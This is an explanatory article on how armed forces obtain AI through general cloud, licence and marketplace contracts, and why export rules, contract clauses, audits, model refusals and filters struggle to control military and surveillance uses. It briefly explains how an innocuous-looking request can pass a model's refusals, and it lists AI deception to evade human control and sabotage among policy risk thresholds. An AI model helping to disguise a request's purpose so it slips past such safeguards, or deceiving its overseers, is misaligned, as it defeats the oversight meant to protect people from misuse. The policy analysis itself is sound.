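# Military and state use of AI supplied through general cloud and software contracts

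## How a military can buy AI without buying a weapon

Armed forces and government agencies now get much of their artificial intelligence through general infrastructure contracts. These contracts cover broad computing services, such as cloud storage, office software or an enterprise licence, rather than one particular use. The AI they include is often dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. Software that transcribes a staff meeting, for example, can also transcribe an intercepted telephone call. A dispute in 2026 drew wide attention to the subject. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wanted contract terms barring certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk,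 according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Most military purchases of AI attract little attention. Suppose a defence ministry signs a five-year agreement with a large cloud company for file storage and email. Its officials negotiate over price, reliability and where the servers will be. Two years later, an administrator finds three services in the account's menu that she does not remember. One transcribes recorded speech, another translates, and the third is a language model that answers questions about documents users give it. The ministry never ran a tender for them. She switches on translation for a logistics office that reads foreign repair manuals, and within a month the intelligence directorate wants to use all three services.

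Google sells a product much like the ministry's. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Services Summary* lists data storage alongside text recognition, speech-to-text and translation. In August 2025 the company made its Gemini language models generally available on the same product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget gives the example of a US defence agency that uses such tools to translate foreign-language audio and documents and make them searchable. In September 2025 Google announced a £400 million contract to supply Distributed Cloud to Britain's Ministry of Defence, Computer Weekly reported, and that November Google Cloud (2025) announced an order from NATO's communications agency. Google advertised the NATO order as "AI-enabled" from the start, so the agency, unlike the ministry in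 the invented example, did not discover the AI later.

### Clouds, models, agreements and closed networks

Cloud computing means using someone else's pool of computers, storage and software over a network, and taking more or less of it as needs change. NIST, the US standards body, includes in its definition that customers can obtain these resources "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". The ministry paid for this convenience, which also lets an administrator add a service in an afternoon without signing a new contract or talking to the supplier.

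A general-purpose AI model is one that its developer has not built for a single job. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, defines it by its generality, its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and the fact that other firms can build it into many different systems. The Act's *Recital 97* separates the model from the system for the sake of legal certainty, and the distinction is useful outside European law too. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The system around it supplies the screen, the data and the user's permissions, and determines what happens to the answer. The same model can draft a leave policy in one system and summarise intercepted messages in another.

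An enterprise agreement sets the terms on which a large organisation buys a supplier's software in bulk. US defence procurement rules, in DFARS's *208.7401 Definitions*, describe an enterprise software agreement as one for designated commercial software or related services such as maintenance, which includes the right to upgraded versions. A product the buyer already pays for can therefore gain abilities it lacked when the agreement was signed.

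The US Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, combined 75 contracts into one with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years, and other defence agencies may also buy under it (U.S. Army, 2025). Danielle Moyer, the contracting official responsible, said that the Army does not have to spend up to the ceiling. It owes only a minimum sum, which she did not disclose, and can then stop, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). She compared the arrangement to an "a la carte menu", with separate prices for separate items. The ministry's agreement involved bundling, the sale of AI together with other services so that the buyer never makes a separate decision about it, but an enterprise agreement does not have to. On Moyer's account, the Army's agreement makes the separate items easier to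 see.

Some of this software runs on classified networks, which governments reserve for secret data. Suppliers need accreditation to work there. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6, for example, covers material up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Classified networks are often also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. At the highest level of security, all the software and data sit on a government's own internal network, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025). Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how such a system is installed. A hardware supplier delivers racks of equipment to the customer's premises. Someone downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive and checks that the files have arrived intact. The system can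 then run without any link to Google.

### Four firms and one question

Up to four firms may be involved in supplying a model to the person who uses it. The developer trains the model and usually publishes an acceptable use policy, a standard list of prohibited uses. The cloud host runs the model on its machines. The integrator builds it into a system for a particular kind of work. The seller of the finished service holds the contract with the end user and may make very little of what it sells.

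Three American companies set up such a chain for US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024. Anthropic supplied Claude, Amazon supplied the managed service that customers use to reach it, and Palantir supplied the platform and the accredited infrastructure, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic has since built separate Claude Gov models for national security customers, and says these also run on Amazon's infrastructure. The seller may be a different company from the supplier. Palantir was a subcontractor on 60 of the 75 contracts that the Army merged, so on most of them the Army was dealing with another firm. One company can also hold several positions. Google develops Gemini, supplies the cloud it runs on and sells the result to NATO.

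Suppose the invented ministry has now hired an integrator. One of its analysts has forty hours of intercepted calls in a language she cannot read, and she wants to know which speakers mention a certain bridge and when they expect to be there. She types the question into the integrator's application. The application checks her permissions, fetches the recordings from storage, and sends them through transcription and then translation services. It picks out the passages that look relevant, adds her question and the integrator's standing instructions, and sends everything to the cloud host. The host confirms that the account is allowed to use the model. It may also run an automatic filter over the text before passing it to the model. The model produces a list of names, places and times. The application plots the list on a map, and the analyst decides what to pass on and to whom.

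In this sequence, the model receives a few pages of translated conversation and a question about a bridge, similar to what a detective or a historian might send, and nobody asks it to find a target. Other requests are more obviously military. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration video, described in Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, an operator asks a chatbot about enemy equipment near friendly forces, then uses it to order drone reconnaissance and generate several plans of attack. Systems of this type are in service. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven, a military intelligence platform, until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026, as Palantir's technology chief confirmed in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

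Firms learn different things from the analyst's question depending on their place in the chain. According to AWS's *Data retention*, when a customer uses Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, the model's developer does not receive the customer's requests or the model's replies. Most models on Bedrock need no human review, but the developers of a few, including Claude Fable 5.2, make it a condition of access. For these models, Amazon keeps the text for up to 30 days and its own staff may read it. Amazon may also run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A classified deployment may well run on different terms, but the commercial arrangement shows that a developer can depend entirely on another firm to notice misuse of its model.

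Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a military gets a model through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern how the military can use it. Any agreement between the developer and the government may then determine less about that use than it appears to.

### How a missile reaches the same ministry

A military normally buys a weapon through a much longer process. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the typical procurement cycle into six phases. For a missile, the ministry would work out what its forces need, write technical requirements, look for suppliers and invite bids, choose among the bids, manage the contract and delivery, and review the outcome. Testing is straightforward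 in principle, because a missile behaves much the same way each time under the same conditions and engineers can measure it against the written requirements.

Legal review is also a fixed part of the process. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, US Directive 3000.09 also requires verification of hardware and software, realistic operational tests and, according to Goussac and Boulanin, approval by senior officials before formal development and fielding. A purpose-built targeting program can go through the same process because the ministry can specify its task, such as identifying armoured vehicles in aerial photographs with no more than a given error rate.

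Developing a weapon can take more than a decade. US planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Many armed forces now consider that pace unworkable for AI, whose product cycles last weeks or months.

No requirement document for the ministry's language model mentioned intercepted calls, so the model was not tested against such a requirement. It would still have faced some scrutiny, because firms that supply software for high-security government work need accreditation, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted. But a security accreditation concerns how well a system protects its data, so a system can meet that standard even if an analyst uses it for something nobody considered.

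Goussac and Boulanin describe military AI as typically "an enabling technology, rather than a discrete capability or standalone item", which a military may acquire inside a new platform, as an upgrade, or as software that many systems share. They also discuss "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud. The buyer therefore cannot assume that it is getting a finished product that it can test once and accept. They say responsible procurement requires, among other things, explicit, well-defined uses and an independent ability to test suppliers' claims.

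### What each means of control needs

Governments and suppliers have five ways to limit what happens in the chain from developer to analyst. Each depends on a different condition, and anyone can check which of those conditions a contract meets, whether the buyer is an invented ministry or the Pentagon.

Capability-specific governance means rules that apply because of what a system can do, regardless of who buys it or why. Such a rule has to name something identifiable. For a missile, it can name a range and a payload. For AI, it might name a separately listed product, a model version or a test score. Officials then have to be able to tell when a system covered by the rule has arrived, even if it came in an update to software the ministry already had.

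An audit is possible only if somebody kept records and the customer lets the auditor read them. If Bedrock is set to zero-retention mode, Amazon writes no requests or replies to durable storage, so it has no text to examine afterwards. On an air-gapped network, the auditor also has to get into the building. A central question between Microsoft and Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that used Microsoft's cloud, was how much a supplier can learn about a secretive customer.

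A contract clause that restricts how a model is used achieves little unless a party with the right to object learns of a breach and can act on it. Tillipman notes that contracts bind only those who sign them, and argues that enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls a supplier can maintain once its model is inside someone else's system. In the ministry's case, the developer may have signed a contract only with the integrator. Someone must also have the authority to decide what the clause means when the two sides disagree.

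**A refusal needs a recognisable request.** A model refuses when it declines a task because of its training or instructions. It can respond only to the input it receives from the integrator's application. A request for plans of attack has an obvious purpose, but the purpose of the question about the bridge is clear only if the surrounding text reveals it. Any filters that the developer or host runs around the model have the same problem if they work from the same text.

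**AI can be withdrawn only if it can be separated from the rest of the system** and someone is able to remove it. The ministry's supplier might be able to switch off the language model and leave email running, or the integrator might have built so much on the model that the whole application stops. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its cloud, DataCentreNews UK reported. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require a customer whose subscription ends to stop using the software and delete every copy, and the customer has to do the deleting because Google cannot reach the network.

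## What makes an AI capability dual-use

The ministry's translation service processes an intercepted call the same way it processes a repair manual. Whether that makes it dual-use depends on whether one is talking about a capability, a product, a service or a use, and arguments over military AI often confuse these. A capability is something a system can do, such as turning speech into text. A product is a package with a name, a version and a price, and it usually contains many capabilities. A service is a product that the supplier runs for the customer, so the supplier can change it and often measure or stop it. A use is what a particular person does with any of these, on particular data and for some purpose.

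A developer can test a capability before release, and a seller knows which products a customer has ordered. The company hosting a service can usually see how much of it the customer consumes, but often only the customer knows how the service is being used.

Goussac and Boulanin define military AI by its use. They count only AI used in operational activities such as intelligence, command and weapons. They exclude logistics, health services and personnel management because operational AI raises questions under international law that most office functions do not. On this definition, the translation service became military AI when the intelligence directorate began using it, even though its code was the same as when only the logistics office had it.

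### Three definitions

Export-control law determines what sellers need a licence to send abroad. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines a dual-use item as anything, including software and technical know-how, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also covers items that can help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Read literally, it covers nearly everything in an office, including spreadsheet software, which both armies and civilian businesses use.

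An item that meets the definition does not automatically need an export licence. Exporters need one for items in the regulation's Annex I, a technical list whose categories include lasers, navigation equipment, computers and telecommunications, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Unlisted items may need one under catch-all rules that depend on their intended use. One of these rules concerns "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo, which is narrowly defined as building the item into listed military goods, or using certain equipment or unfinished products to develop, produce or maintain such goods. This definition does not obviously cover an embargoed army that uses a translation service on intercepted calls.

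Another catch-all, added in 2021, covers cyber-surveillance items. These are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by gathering or analysing data from computer and communications networks. Exporters must notify the authorities if they know that a customer intends to use an unlisted item of this kind for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), "specially designed" means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, though the item may have other uses. A translation service designed for businesses and travellers does not meet that definition, whoever buys it. The exporter must also know that the misuse is intended, not merely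 that it is possible.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in 2024 that the EU's list included only surveillance tools built for police and intelligence agencies, which they call "single-use", and no "truly dual-use" surveillance technology. Governments had avoided listing such technology for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools. Exporters and authorities had also made little use of the catch-all, and Bromley and Maletta think one likely reason is that exporters were unsure how to apply it.

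In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use" in a different sense. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
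- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The definition was based on what a model could do, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

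The order set its computing threshold separately from this definition, as a stopgap for deciding who had to report to the government until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. A company can calculate these figures before it trains a model, which makes them convenient for regulators, but they measure computation rather than what the model can do.

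President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). His Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, also focuses on capability. It calls for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to determine which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers then choose whether to let the government examine those models before release.

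The companies that build the most advanced models have capability thresholds of their own, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have drawn on such frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026:

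| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop them |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, given how much people rely on it and what it has access to |
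| Automated research | Do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI |

Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research for the automated research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, basing the judgement on the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

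OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

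"Dual-use" means both civilian and military in export law, but in the revoked order it meant both useful and dangerous, and the developers' thresholds follow that second idea. A defence ministry that uses AI to translate a million telephone calls is putting it to military use, but the translation software is far below all four of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Four AI functions and a spreadsheet

An army can plan an artillery barrage with a spreadsheet, but nobody proposes to license spreadsheets as weapons. If one of these definitions cannot distinguish an AI function from a spreadsheet, it is too broad to base a rule on.

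| Function | EU export law | Order 14110 (revoked) | Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription with translation | Dual-use, but office versions need no licence as listed items | Not on this ability alone | Not covered |
| Object recognition | Dual-use; face recognition is a borderline surveillance item | Not on this ability alone | Not covered |
| Code writing | Dual-use; some software for creating or delivering hacking tools is listed | Covered if it enables powerful automated attacks | Covered at OpenAI's Critical level |
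| Document summary | Dual-use, but office versions need no licence as listed items | Not on this ability alone | Not covered |
| Spreadsheet | Dual-use, but office versions need no licence as listed items | Not covered | Not covered |

Many transcription models would have been too small to fall under the order. The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly released transcription model, has about 1.5 billion parameters, well short of the "tens of billions" the order required. A large language model that also translates might have met the definition, but because of what it could do with pathogens or software flaws rather than because it translates.

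Whether recognition software counts as a cyber-surveillance item depends partly on what it recognises. The Council of the European Union excludes the surveillance of "objects, sites or machines as such" from its guidelines on cyber-surveillance. Software that identifies bridges or armoured vehicles in aerial photographs is therefore not a cyber-surveillance item, even if it has military uses. Face recognition can qualify if it analyses stored video and its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. SIPRI's researchers find the condition of covert surveillance hard to apply to footage from street cameras, because the cameras are in plain view.

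Code writing is the only one of the four that the capability-based definitions cover, and they cover it only at the highest levels of skill. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the capabilities that help defenders find and fix security flaws can also help attackers exploit them. A developer can test how good a model is at breaking into systems. No comparable test would show that a model has become dangerously good at summarising documents, and none of the three definitions gives a regulator a reason to treat an ordinary summariser differently from a spreadsheet.

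### From a recording to a ranked list

Suppose the ministry's intelligence directorate intercepts 20,000 telephone calls a day, averaging three minutes each, for a total of 1,000 hours of speech. Hearing it all would take 125 linguists, each listening for eight hours a day, and the directorate has ten. Before it had AI, it could hear at most 8% of what it collected, and somebody had to guess which calls were worth the time.

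The directorate now sends every recording to the transcription service, which returns text with timestamps and speaker labels. Companies transcribe their staff meetings in the same way. The translation service then translates the text into the ministry's language, as it does for the logistics office. A search tool like those people use on old emails indexes the results. An analyst searches for two village names and a phone number and gets 400 calls. The language model summarizes each call in three lines, as a complaints department might summarize its letters.

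Finally, she asks the model to score each call from 1 to 10 on how likely the speakers are to be planning an attack, and to sort the calls by score. Sales teams rank potential customers similarly, and a spreadsheet with a scoring formula could do this more crudely. An officer reads the top twenty calls and decides whose phone to monitor continuously and perhaps whom to arrest.

Each step is an ordinary office function, but together they form a surveillance system that lets the directorate search everything said on the intercepted lines, including calls made months before it took any interest in the callers. The Guardian reported a similar case in 2025, in which Israel's Unit 8200 stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud.

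The combined system can also be much less reliable than any of its services, which a buyer who tested them one at a time could miss. Suppose each of the five steps handles a given call correctly 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. Then about 77% of calls (0.95⁵) pass through all five steps without an error. The officer sees only a score and three lines of text, which may not reveal an error in the other 23%.

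EU law lists something close to this in Annex I, under entry 5D001.e. The entry covers communication monitoring software, which police use to search intercepted communications by "hard selectors", such as a name or phone number, and then to map a person's contacts or track their movements. A company that sold the directorate's whole system as a finished product might well need a licence to export it. The Council's guidelines also accept that a complete system, including its AI, can be a cyber-surveillance item even when some of its parts are not. But no company sold the ministry a complete system, because the ministry bought office functions and joined them together itself.

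### Why capability rules fail here

The argument against relying on capability rules for such a system has five premises.

1. **A capability rule ignores the buyer and the purpose.** This is true by definition, and it is the main attraction of such rules, since officials do not have to guess at anyone's motives.

2. **Each function does the same thing to an intercepted call as to office material.** This holds for clear speech in a common language. It is less certain for a rare dialect on a noisy military radio channel, where the supplier may have to adapt its model using recordings that few civilian customers would have. A rule could apply to that adaptation, but most telephone calls would not require it.

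3. **A rule therefore covers both the office and the surveillance system, or neither.** A limit on volume looks like a way round this, because few offices transcribe 1,000 hours of speech a day. But a call centre with 200 staff who each talk for five hours produces exactly that much.

4. **Governments will not restrict transcription for everybody.** This is a political judgement, and the EU's reluctance to list truly dual-use surveillance tools supports it. Governments might accept a cheaper measure, such as making customers register. For a function this common, though, the register would list much of the economy and say little about who was intercepting calls.

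5. **The surveillance power comes from combining the functions and applying them to intercepted data.** The customer does both after the sale. A rule about the assembled system, such as the Annex I entry, is easiest to enforce when somebody sells it already assembled.

These premises are sound for ordinary speech and text, where a rule based on capability alone cannot single out the ministry's system, but they do not hold for everything else in a general-purpose cloud.

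### Functions that sellers restrict separately

Face identification is the best counterexample. It compares one face with a stored gallery of many people and returns the closest matches. Face detection only finds that a picture contains a face, and verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as at a passport gate. A cloud provider can offer these as three separate commands, and identification works only after the customer supplies a gallery.

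Microsoft announced in June 2022 that Azure customers would have to apply for access to face identification and verification and explain their intended use. Basic face detection stayed open to everyone. In June 2020, Amazon had banned police from using face recognition in its Rekognition service for one year, and in May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. Both limits are company policies, which the companies can change without a legislature's approval, so anyone relying on them in December 2026 would need to check the current service terms.

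Only Microsoft's limit is fully a capability rule, because every customer who wants the function has to apply. Amazon's ban covered only police forces, so other customers, including military intelligence services, could still use the function. The ban was still simple to write because face recognition was a distinct function that Amazon could name. With a general model that accepts pictures, a user can ask who is in a photograph, so the seller has no separate function to lock and has to rely on the model's refusals or on filters.

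For some subjects, filters can restrict one capability of a general model while leaving the rest available. Anthropic uses classifier guards, which automatically screen what passes between user and model, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It exempts some trusted users, so a vetted laboratory could get answers that a stranger could not. This filtering is practical because few customers have a good reason to ask for such help, and because such requests tend to be recognizable by their subject matter. Anthropic still says it cannot guarantee that the filters will stop attackers who keep adapting.

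The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those capabilities prompted the order, which applied to the whole model.

A capability is easiest to separate from a system's other capabilities when it needs its own command, an unusual input or a recognisable subject, and when it has few enough legitimate users for the supplier to vet. Face identification on a cloud platform and help with biological weapons both meet these conditions fairly well. Object recognition meets them when a supplier trains it on particular military targets, but not when it labels whatever is in a photograph. A developer cannot remove a model's ability to find flaws in code and keep its ability to fix them, but it can measure when the model becomes able to attack well-protected systems unaided and restrict access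 to that level of capability.

Transcription, translation, search, summary and ranking do not meet these conditions. A supplier can list each of them separately and switch any of them off for a customer, but to switch them off for intercepted calls alone, it must know which recordings those are.

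## How AI enters through contracts signed for something else

The ministry never bought transcription. The service appeared in an account it already had, and somebody switched it on, so there was no sale at which the supplier could ask about intercepted calls. AI reaches governments in this indirect way through bundling, embedding or integration, terms that people often use interchangeably.

AI is bundled when it comes in the same contract as other services, as the ministry's translation service came with storage and email. That service still has its own name and can be switched on or off separately. AI is embedded when it is part of another product, such as a button added to a word processor to summarise the open document, and users may not think of it as a separate tool. Integration concerns who builds the system, as when Palantir built Claude into Maven. The three can overlap. Microsoft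 embeds its Copilot assistant in Word and Excel, and an agency may also get Copilot bundled with its Microsoft licence.

A customer that changes its mind can usually switch off a bundled service without help. It can switch off an embedded feature only if the supplier provides a way to do so. To remove an integrated model, it needs the integrator to rebuild part of the application.

### A cloud catalogue that grows after signature

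The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on it in December 2022, with a ceiling of $9 billion. Amazon's copy, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), is dated 7 December, one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* defines artificial intelligence and machine learning in its glossary, so the department expected AI of some kind. It could not have listed the language models that Amazon or Google would be selling three years later, but the contract did not require it to.

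JWCC requires each supplier's military services to be equivalent to its commercial ones in capability and price at every level of classification, which the work statement calls "commercial parity". Suppliers had 18 months to meet this requirement. Whenever a supplier adds a service to its commercial catalogue, it has 30 days to submit that service to the Pentagon for authorisation. The contracting officer, who has authority over the contract, can grant exceptions to some requirements. Microsoft advertises "commercial parity and pricing" as one of JWCC's attractions.

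Suppose Amazon releases a speech-analysis service to all its customers on 1 March. It must submit the service to the Pentagon by 31 March, whether or not anyone in the armed forces has asked for it. Security officials examine it and authorise it for data up to some level of secrecy. Amazon can then add it to the military catalogue if three other conditions hold:

- The price is no higher than the commercial price.
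- The licence repeats, paragraph for paragraph, wording that the Pentagon has already approved.
- Amazon lists the addition in its next report of catalogue changes.

The service should appear in the catalogue within 24 hours. The contracting officer has nothing to negotiate, and a unit with an open order may be able to start using the service from the supplier's website.

These conditions cover security, price and paperwork, but not what the service does or how a particular unit intends to use it. The unit and its lawyers may well ask about function and use themselves, though a service can enter the catalogue without anyone having asked.

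The Pentagon kept considerable power over the catalogue. The contracting officer can order the removal of any item, and the government can audit the change reports. Suppliers must provide a way to block any service for everyone, for one workspace or for a single user. They must also offer every service in a package separately, so that customers don't have to buy one service to get another. An official who thinks an intelligence unit should not have speech analysis can therefore stop it, but she has to notice that the service has arrived, and under the contract new services arrive routinely.

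The supplier's own terms count for less under JWCC than they usually do. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that US agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are then the starting point. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and may want more money.

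JWCC is also a purchase of commercial services, but each supplier had to accept an addendum that overrides its licence wherever the two conflict. Terms that a supplier posts on a website do not bind the government. The government refuses to promise not to use a service "in any manner which could cause serious bodily injury to any person", because it considers the wording vague and overbroad. It does agree to obey federal law and to use services consistently with their licences, so a narrower restriction might still apply. A supplier that suspects a breach is not allowed to switch the service off and has to pursue a formal contract dispute instead. A customer with $9 billion to spend can evidently replace a supplier's default commercial terms.

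### Licences, price lists, marketplaces and subcontracts

Most public bodies have less bargaining power than that, and many get AI as an addition to office software they already use. Tillipman's examples are Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The supplier decides when to offer the feature, and the agency's IT staff decide whether to turn it on. Because the feature is an upgrade to an existing licence, the existing terms apply to it. An agency that wants different terms for the AI alone has to renegotiate what Tillipman calls "the entire enterprise deal", so the supplier's defaults usually stand.

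The ministry's lawyer would like a clause requiring the supplier to keep records of every summary the AI writes. The supplier can reply that the agreement covers email, storage and word processing for 40,000 staff at a discounted price, and that it is willing to renegotiate all of it. She would be risking a higher price for everyone's email to get one clause about a feature that few people have tried yet. A security team may still check the feature before anyone switches it on, but there is no purchase to trigger the review a procurement officer would normally do.

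Agencies can also buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates on behalf of the whole US government. GSA agrees on prices and terms with a vendor and puts the products on a schedule, from which agencies place orders. The official who negotiates the terms may therefore not know whether the customer will be a parks department or an intelligence command. The agency inherits GSA's terms and has little authority to alter them. Tillipman writes that if GSA accepted the vendor's acceptable use policy, the agency generally cannot override it.

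GSA has also used its position to get AI at almost no cost. In August 2025 it announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency. In September GSA announced up to 12 months of free Copilot for agencies with Microsoft's top-tier government licence. These prices save money, at least at first, but they also remove a usual occasion for scrutiny. An official who wants to spend $5 million on software has to explain what it is for, but is unlikely to be asked for a business case to spend 47 cents.

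A cloud company may also run a marketplace, an online shop where its customers can get other companies' products. JWCC requires one. Under its rules, if a Pentagon office wants a start-up's language model from Amazon's marketplace, for example, the start-up sets the price, and Amazon may not add a margin or impose its own licence terms. The government has to negotiate the licence with the start-up, unless it has already done so under another contract. Security officials must accredit the model before it goes on sale, and Amazon handles the billing. The office has more choice than it would with Amazon's products alone, but JWCC's negotiators may never have seen the start-up's licence. The work statement does require that licence to comply with JWCC's terms.

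When the government gets AI through an integrator, the integrator chooses the model and the government buys the finished system. The developer is then a subcontractor or a supplier to one. According to the JWCC work statement, the government has no "privity of contract" (direct contractual relationship) with subcontractors. Its suppliers must notify the contracting officer of every subcontract, at every tier, so officials can find out that a particular developer is involved. Reviewers test or accredit the system as a whole. If the integrator later changes the model, they need some other way to learn that the system's behaviour may have changed.

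Under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a US agency can negotiate its own terms on use, data, transparency and governance, which would suit a buyer with unusual requirements. Tillipman finds that agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI because it takes longer and involves more procedure, and that the Pentagon's leaders have favoured quick commercial purchases.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

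On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a web portal for its staff to use commercial AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, announced that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week (DefenseScoop, 2025). The only product at first was Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) described as the first "enterprise AI" on the portal. Gemini for Government is cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

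Many of the 3 million had no warning before a pop-up appeared on their screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. At least one senior Army official and colleagues in the same office wondered whether somebody was hacking their computers, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on earlier reporting by DefenseScoop. A memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained the message. It recommended the service for tasks such as writing documents and research, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The Department of War offered free training and quoted Hegseth as saying it was "embedding generative AI into our daily battle rhythm".

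The portal has grown steadily since. In March 2026 Google introduced Agent Designer, which lets staff build their own AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Kelly (2026) presented it in *Gemini for Government* as "a new feature" of the product the Pentagon already had. In April the Pentagon added two newer Gemini models, according to Salcedo (2026) in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*. Agent Designer seems the bigger change for anyone trying to keep track of uses. A reviewer who tested a chatbot in December would have known roughly what it could do for a clerk, but by March the clerk could build an agent the reviewer had never seen.

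ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026, also at Impact Level 5. The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to automate repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon also announced that OpenAI's product would get "additional features sequenced over time". Officials had planned to add Claude as well, until the dispute with Anthropic.

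In January 2026, between the portal's launch and these additions, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a much stricter timetable. It required the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy. It also called for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts.

JWCC also has a 30-day limit, but it covers only the time from a service's commercial release to the day the supplier submits it for authorisation. Officials can then take as long as they need. Hegseth's target covers the whole period from public release to deployment, so a supplier that used all the time JWCC allows would leave officials no days to examine the model. Officials could meet the target by authorising a platform once and treating each new model on it as an update. That would make sense for data security, which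 depends heavily on the platform, but less sense for a model's reliability or its tendency to follow dangerous instructions, both of which can change between versions.

The actual pace has been slower than the target, at least for new suppliers. In December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow Gemini, but that took almost nine months.

### Four agreements that named AI openly

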